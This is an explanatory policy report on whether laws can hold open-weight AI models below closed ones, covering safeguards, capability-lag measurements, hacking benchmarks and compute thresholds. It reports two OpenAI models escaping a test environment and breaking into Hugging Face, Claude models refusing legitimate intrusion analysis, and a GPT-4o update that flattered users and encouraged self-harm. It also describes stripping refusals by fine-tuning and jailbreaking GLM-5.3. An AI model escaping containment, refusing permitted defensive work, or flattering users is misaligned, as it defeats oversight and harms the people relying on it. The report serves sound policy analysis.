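# Whether regulation can keep open-weight AI models less capable than closed ones when some countries do not cooperate

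## Open and closed weights, and the argument that limits cannot hold

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a service, such as a chatbot. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of most of their leading models.

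Some people want the law to keep open-weight models less capable than closed ones, because nobody can take a dangerous model back once its weights are public. But a country's law mostly binds the developers inside it, and users can download models from abroad. If the United States banned publishing models above some level of capability and China did not, Chinese models above that level could still reach users in the United States and everywhere else. Many people conclude that such a limit cannot work, but this conclusion depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

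### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights through a great deal of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of the text that comes next. The largest open models have a trillion or more weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. The weights are expensive to produce, but the program that does the arithmetic is short and easy to obtain, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

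An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a release open withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still retrain it for their own purposes, which is why the debate over limits concerns the weights. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. People without such hardware can rent it or pay a company to run the model for them.

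Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as training compute and data grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, so a country's supply of advanced chips affects how strong a model its companies can train.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that this takes much less compute than training from scratch. A closed model can therefore help make open models more capable even though its weights never leave its developer's servers.

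### What a developer gives up by publishing

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that developers not publish the weights of the most capable tier of models. It lists what developers can do with models they host: monitor use, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off users, improve safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Developers can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

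Monitoring is the first safeguard lost when a company publishes a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are and look for patterns of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that after publication the company cannot see what people do with their copies or trace a particular abuse to its source. Z.ai, which itself publishes open-weight models, developed the framework with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. Open models run on any adequate hardware, so, as Stanford HAI notes, no central source of data records how far they have spread.

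A hosted model usually has two kinds of protection: training to refuse certain requests, which is stored in the weights, and separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a user can undo the current versions in minutes with a few dozen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to switch off safeguards.

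Closed models have weaknesses too. Users find prompts that get round refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can at least notice and respond. In open models, removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, holds up better than other defences. The institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. It works best for knowledge that a developer can separate out, such as parts of biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same skills.

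A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to recall the model or make users update it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month. If it had a fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but only users who chose to install it would get the correction, and users who liked the fault would have no reason to.

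### Why some people want open models held back, and others do not

The worry is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users will have neither the skill nor the desire to remove a model's safeguards, and sees the danger in the highly motivated few. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a small demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model, whose guardrails had already been removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The demonstration shows that the model's original refusals gave little protection, but not whether the answer was correct or added anything to what a library holds. Making the virus would also take more than an answer.

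Amodei thinks biology is especially dangerous because an attack may be quick, while making and distributing vaccines to defend against it takes years. Even so, he says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. So not everyone who shares this worry wants a ceiling, meaning a fixed level of capability above which nobody may publish weights.

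The most prominent case against restriction was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Nvidia, Meta and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed it, and so did OpenAI, whose main business is closed models. The letter's economic argument is that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and that competition among many suppliers lowers prices. Researchers have a separate interest in open weights, because some work on how models function internally requires them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best of the day.

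The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. An incident from the same month partly supports this. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. A version of Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 did the work instead. The obstacle was the refusals, though, and a developer can also lift those for defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did when it restricted its Mythos model to trusted organisations. Amodei replies to the letter that attackers may gain at least as much as defenders from broad access, and one incident cannot settle whether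 he is right.

Independence from suppliers is another reason to use open weights, and it persuades governments in particular. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its newest models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide. A ministry that relied on those models suddenly lost access to them, which would not have happened if it had been running downloaded weights.

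### Cooperating and non-cooperating countries

A cooperating country here means one that applies an agreed limit on publishing weights to its own developers. "Non-cooperating" is a neutral term for any country that does not. Its government may think the risk is small or want its companies' models to spread abroad, or it may never have passed a law on the subject.

Either China or the United States could be the country that does not cooperate. People in Washington usually cast China in that role, and Chinese companies currently publish the strongest open models. But Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from releasing weights if it chose, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has already drafted export controls on some AI technologies. The United States appears to have left open-weight models out of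 its voluntary safety reviews, and in August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of a new model. If China adopted a ceiling first and American companies kept publishing models above it, the same problem would arise with the United States as the non-cooperating country.

### The argument for failure

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Anyone, anywhere, can copy weights that a developer in one country has published.
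2. At least one country without the limit can train models above it.
3. Developers in that country will publish those models.
4. Cooperating countries cannot keep the copies from the people whom the limit was meant to stop.

If all four are true, the limit fails, because it holds back the developers who obey it while the people it was aimed at use a foreign model. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes in order to disagree, argues that an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights.

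*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a related argument mathematically. Suppose a laboratory withholds a model. Each group of people then waits a random time for an adequate substitute. The group may build one, steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign release, and its wait ends when the first of these routes succeeds. If each route has a constant chance per year of succeeding, the rates add up to a total rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

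Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Nobody has measured these rates. After one year, about 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, have a rate near zero, so almost all of them would still be waiting.

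In these terms, the first three premises imply a new route that is open to everybody. Once a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, anyone can obtain them without waiting, whatever their rate was before. The change is largest for opportunistic attackers, whom withholding had delayed most. Until then, the limit does delay people, so someone who wants a permanent barrier and someone content with a year's delay can accept all four premises and still disagree about whether the limit has failed.

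Informed people dispute each of the last three premises. Amodei holds that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Even if he is right, premise 2 could still hold, because a Chinese model could trail the best American one and still exceed a fixed ceiling. Webster expects Beijing to stop open releases if it comes to see risks that it cannot mitigate and that outweigh the benefits. Premise 3 would then be false. MacCarthy disputes premise 4, pointing out that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

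The argument also assumes that a cooperating country can bind its own developers. But a government might lack the legal power to forbid publication, or a company might move abroad to avoid the rule. The limit would then fail at home, whatever China did.

### Whether anyone can call published weights back

Both sides agree on premise 1. Even Microsoft's letter, which opposes restrictions, says that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

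In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. Microsoft could not recall the model, even though it is one of the largest software companies and had every right to the file.

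A government would struggle to do better. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls on hardware have worked reasonably well where the hardware is physical and traceable. A weight file is neither, since copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Some holders will also deliberately keep their copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises states that depend on foreign AI to keep weights they have lawfully obtained, and the machines to run them, in case a distribution channel closes.

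The UK AI Security Institute notes that after a model's weights are published, halting downloads can still slow its spread, and the developer can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A downloaded copy also keeps the capability it had at release unless its owner fine-tunes it. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries which adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release. A government can still prevent that release, but it cannot undo the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since 27 July 2026. A limit on publication can therefore bind only models whose weights have not yet been released.

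## What it means for open models to stay less capable

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants open models to stay weaker has to decide before release which ones developers may publish. "Weaker than closed models" is too ambiguous a standard for that decision because it can describe three different aims.

Suppose F(t) is the capability of the best closed model at time t and O(t) is that of the best open one. A ceiling C would be a fixed limit on open models that does not rise as closed models improve, so O(t) ≤ C at all times. A minimum lag L would let a developer publish a model once closed models had been at its level for a set time, such as a year, so O(t) ≤ F(t − L). A minimum difference D would keep the best open model a set distance below the best closed one, however much time has passed, so F(t) − O(t) ≥ D.

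### Three aims, applied to two models

Two open models from late 2026 show how much these aims can differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323. Moonshot published its model's weights 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, and Amazon did so after 175 days.

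A required lag of five months would have let Amazon publish when it did and made Moonshot wait until February 2027. A ceiling of 330 points would have allowed Ergo and blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro permanently. A required difference of 40 points would also have blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, but only until a closed model scored 377.

A fixed lag delays a danger but doesn't prevent it. Suppose closed models become able in month T to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under a minimum lag of L months, developers may publish open models with the same ability from month T + L, and a longer lag only moves that date. A minimum difference in capability, D, also delays the danger, until closed models are D beyond the dangerous ability. If closed models stopped improving, a lag rule would let open models catch up completely, while a difference rule would hold them below closed ones indefinitely.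 Only a ceiling set below the dangerous ability keeps it out of open models permanently, but a ceiling would leave people who rely on open weights further behind each year that closed models improved.

The value of a delay depends on the danger. Software makers can fix a flaw once they know about it, so a few months' head start can do lasting good. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders in April 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The same few months would help much less against a new virus if, as Amodei argues, vaccines take years to make and distribute. A gap in capability matters most where attackers and defenders compete directly, for instance when a company uses a closed model to detect an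 intruder who is using an open one.

### How far behind open models are

Open models already trail closed ones, though no law requires them to. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model and counting the days between the two releases. Using this method, Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The latest releases were 64 and 175 days behind. Across all these releases, the lag has not steadily grown or shrunk.

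The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, so any single figure depends partly on when it was measured.

Averaging over many days removes that effect. The research group Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data. It counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous test. When it required the best estimate of the open model's score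 to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The average gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI has found that the frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months, which fits the stricter estimate better than the headline estimate of four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found average gaps of three months and 7 points. So open models were not catching up in general capability in early 2026, and may have fallen slightly further behind.

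The choice of tests can matter as much as the date. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. If a law required a six-month lag without naming the tests, there would be room to dispute whether GLM-5.2 complied.

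Differences in score are harder still to compare over time. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June against 60 for the best closed model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by 1 September the difference was three points on a slightly revised version of the index. New open or closed releases can change the difference within weeks. A fixed set of tests also separates models poorly when they all fail or all approach full marks. To allow for this, the research firm SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for different periods and set the best score in each period to 100.

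### What the hacking tests found

The most detailed measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest were suited to a technically trained person with little security knowledge, and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models that were four months older, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, did about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months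 older.

The other kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. On a range called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range applies only to the best open model. V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for hacking. The 2025 figures come from internal evaluations, so outsiders cannot check them. But CAISI reached the same view of GLM-5.2 as AISI, judging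 it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

The newest closed models that AISI matched to open ones were from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

The next candidate was Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot offered as a hosted service from 16 July before publishing the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out and found it much less capable than the strongest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

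One of their tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to develop each flaw into an attack, and its score depends on how far it gets. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5.

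The averages don't show that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, but failed attempts are riskier in a real company than on the range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

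The security firm Irregular also tested Kimi K3, using its own copy of the model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks, at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first challenges early in 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open model to solve any later that year. It solved nothing in FrontierCyber, a harder suite that requires original vulnerability research on real targets.

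Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 only a month after Kimi K3 came out. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company at first gave access only to selected security partners. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's. Z.ai ran that test itself, but the claimed doubling is consistent with the 24% that the British and American testers had measured for GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's account, GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench but beat both on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws.

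Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lagged depend on the comparison. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged its ability to build complete attacks similar to that of Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months, using an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). None of these later results shows a continuation of the narrowing that AISI saw between 2025 and mid-2026.

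### Whether the tests underrate open models

A test can miss some of a model's abilities without enough elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through better instructions, suitable tools, a larger budget or extra training. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with the weights could draw out more, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples of successful hacking.

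A model's results can depend heavily on how many tokens it can use. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens raised the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, but tokens from open models cost less. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs help when a model succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did, but they don't help with a step the model can never complete.

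Other errors make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds Kimi K3 brittle in a way that suggests the same tuning (*Import AI 465*). Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models private, so the true frontier can be further ahead than public comparisons show. AISI expects its own underestimate to be slight, but nobody has estimated the size of the opposite errors, so it is unclear whether the published lags are too long or too short overall.

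However, an attacker without privileged access may already find a less capable open model more useful than a closed one, because what a model can do matters less for misuse than what the attacker can get it to do. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

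### How the lag can shrink while the difference grows

In July, AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones was shrinking, and its joint test with CAISI found a large difference in capability. Both findings can be true if closed models are improving quickly, because they then make a lot of progress even in a short time. If capability doubles every d months, a closed model that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as an open one.

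Closed models can become further ahead in capability even as open models trail them by fewer months. This happens whenever the time capability takes to double falls by a larger proportion than the lag. Suppose capability doubles every eight months and open models are eight months behind, so closed models are twice as capable. If the lag then shrinks by almost a third, to 5.5 months, while the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, closed models are 5.5/4.7, or about 1.17, doublings ahead. They are then about 2.25 times as capable.

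The lags of 8 and 5.5 months are the midpoints of AISI's two ranges. The doubling times are assumptions, and the result depends on them. Lyptus Research measured progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can handle, counted in the time a human would need. By that measure hacking ability doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 to 2026, but every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards. If the faster rate held throughout 2025 and 2026, the difference shrank along with the lag:

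| Case | Lag (months) | Doubling time (months) | Closed models' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up: before | 8 | 8 | 2.00 times |
| Progress speeds up: after | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.25 times |
| Steady rate since 2024: before | 8 | 5.7 | 2.65 times |
| Steady rate since 2024: after | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.95 times |

So the difference grew only if progress sped up between the two measurements, and there are some signs that it did. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 for general capability in November, also above the earlier trend. However, two models above the trend are not enough to establish a new doubling time.

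The formula also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. Using data on general tasks from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla estimated that open models lagged by 4.4 months and that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The formula gives the same ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months. But Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued while closed models doubled every 5.5 months, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

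Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the shrinking lag between open and closed models on an Artificial Analysis index, which put it at zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Dborin had also averaged the lag over 18 separate benchmarks and found it flat, at just under five months.

The difference between open and closed models can sensibly be expressed as a ratio when the measure is something like the length of a task, which can double. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier had been rising by a steady number of points a year, so a constant lag in time means a constant difference in points. Whether the difference is growing can therefore depend on the unit, and a law that set a minimum difference would have to choose one.

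Many harmful uses require a certain level of ability, so danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Once an open model reaches that level, its distance from the best closed model no longer matters much. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. Yet in a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each.

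## How a law could define the limit

A developer needs to know before publishing a model whether the law allows it, so a limit has to rest on something people can count or test. Legislators have four main options: the model's training compute, its number of parameters (another word for weights), the dangerous things it can do, and its rank among other models.

| Test | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
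| Training compute | The developer, or an inspector with its records | Before training, from the planned budget |
| Number of parameters | Anyone who has the weights | Before training, from the design |
| Dangerous capability | Skilled testers with access to the weights | After training |
| Rank among models | Anyone who can run the same benchmarks on every model | After training, and only until the next release |

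### Counting operations and parameters

Most existing rules for powerful models set thresholds based on training compute. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Neither threshold limits which models a developer may publish. Proposals for international limits on training vary widely. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four give figures. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27.

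The standard way to estimate training compute appears in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export regulation better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. For each token of training data, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another 4 FLOP per parameter. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs about 6 × N × D FLOP.

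Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those active ones. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is less than a third of a 10^26 limit, though the whole model may have more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has roughly these proportions. Someone who put all 2 trillion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was over the limit.

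Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell early whether a planned model will exceed a limit. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but not the tokens used to train the model, so an inspector needs records from the developer or its data centre to work out the compute.

Distillation complicates the count, because a developer can benefit from someone else's computation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the AI Diffusion Rule required the developer to add the operations spent generating the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Our example model, distilled from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, would have counted as at least 2.3 × 10^26. But a company that copies a rival's outputs is unlikely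 to know how much compute the rival used.

Even an accurate count of training compute can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A limit set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Existing thresholds also exclude inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. People who download the weights can run the model for as long as they can afford.

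A limit on parameters would be simpler to check, but it tracks ability even less well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the two took the same amount of compute to train, yet gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Distillation can also shrink models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A parameter limit would also encourage developers to make strong models compact, which would make them easier for an attacker to run.

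### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

Suppose a legislator sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with less compute cannot yet do a particular dangerous task. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, it is C / r^t after t years. With a threefold fall each year, it drops from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, and developers can then train a model that does the dangerous task while staying under the original limit.

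The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho's estimate includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, which earlier estimates had largely missed.

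| Fall per year | Basis | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after two years | Months until 3 × 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 21 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's earlier estimate, rounded | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6 |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 4.0 × 10^22 | 4 |

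The last column shows when our example model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, could match the performance that originally required 10^26 FLOP. Ho's best guess is about six months.

The range is so wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and because researchers have to make false assumptions, such as that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given time. The rate may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, developers who stay under a limit gain less from new methods than those above it, and the limit loses its effect more slowly. But the experiments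 behind this result used at most 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times less than a 10^26 limit.

Open models that follow closed ones may be a special case, because their developers are trying to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* studies this kind of catch-up by comparing successive models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. It finds that the compute needed fell about sixtyfold a year. The figure depends on how much weight its author gave to each score, so it is better treated as a warning of how fast the compute needed might fall than as a forecast.

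*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold, and that the threshold could eventually become unworkable if algorithms keep improving. In the extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. A law could include a schedule of reductions, but estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the schedule could easily be far too slow, or so fast that it banned harmless models.

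A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold that only the most expensive models exceed at first will soon cover ordinary ones, while efficient models with the dangerous ability stay below it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule combined a compute threshold with a ranking. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Much of the rule covered advanced AI chips. It required a licence to export them anywhere, made exceptions for companies from 18 allied countries and territories, capped sales to most other countries and kept the existing strict rules for China. It would also have been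 the first export control on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and the government would normally refuse one for destinations outside the allied group. The rule also covered weights produced in other countries with chips subject to American export law. Foreign customers could still use the models through a hosted service.

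The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

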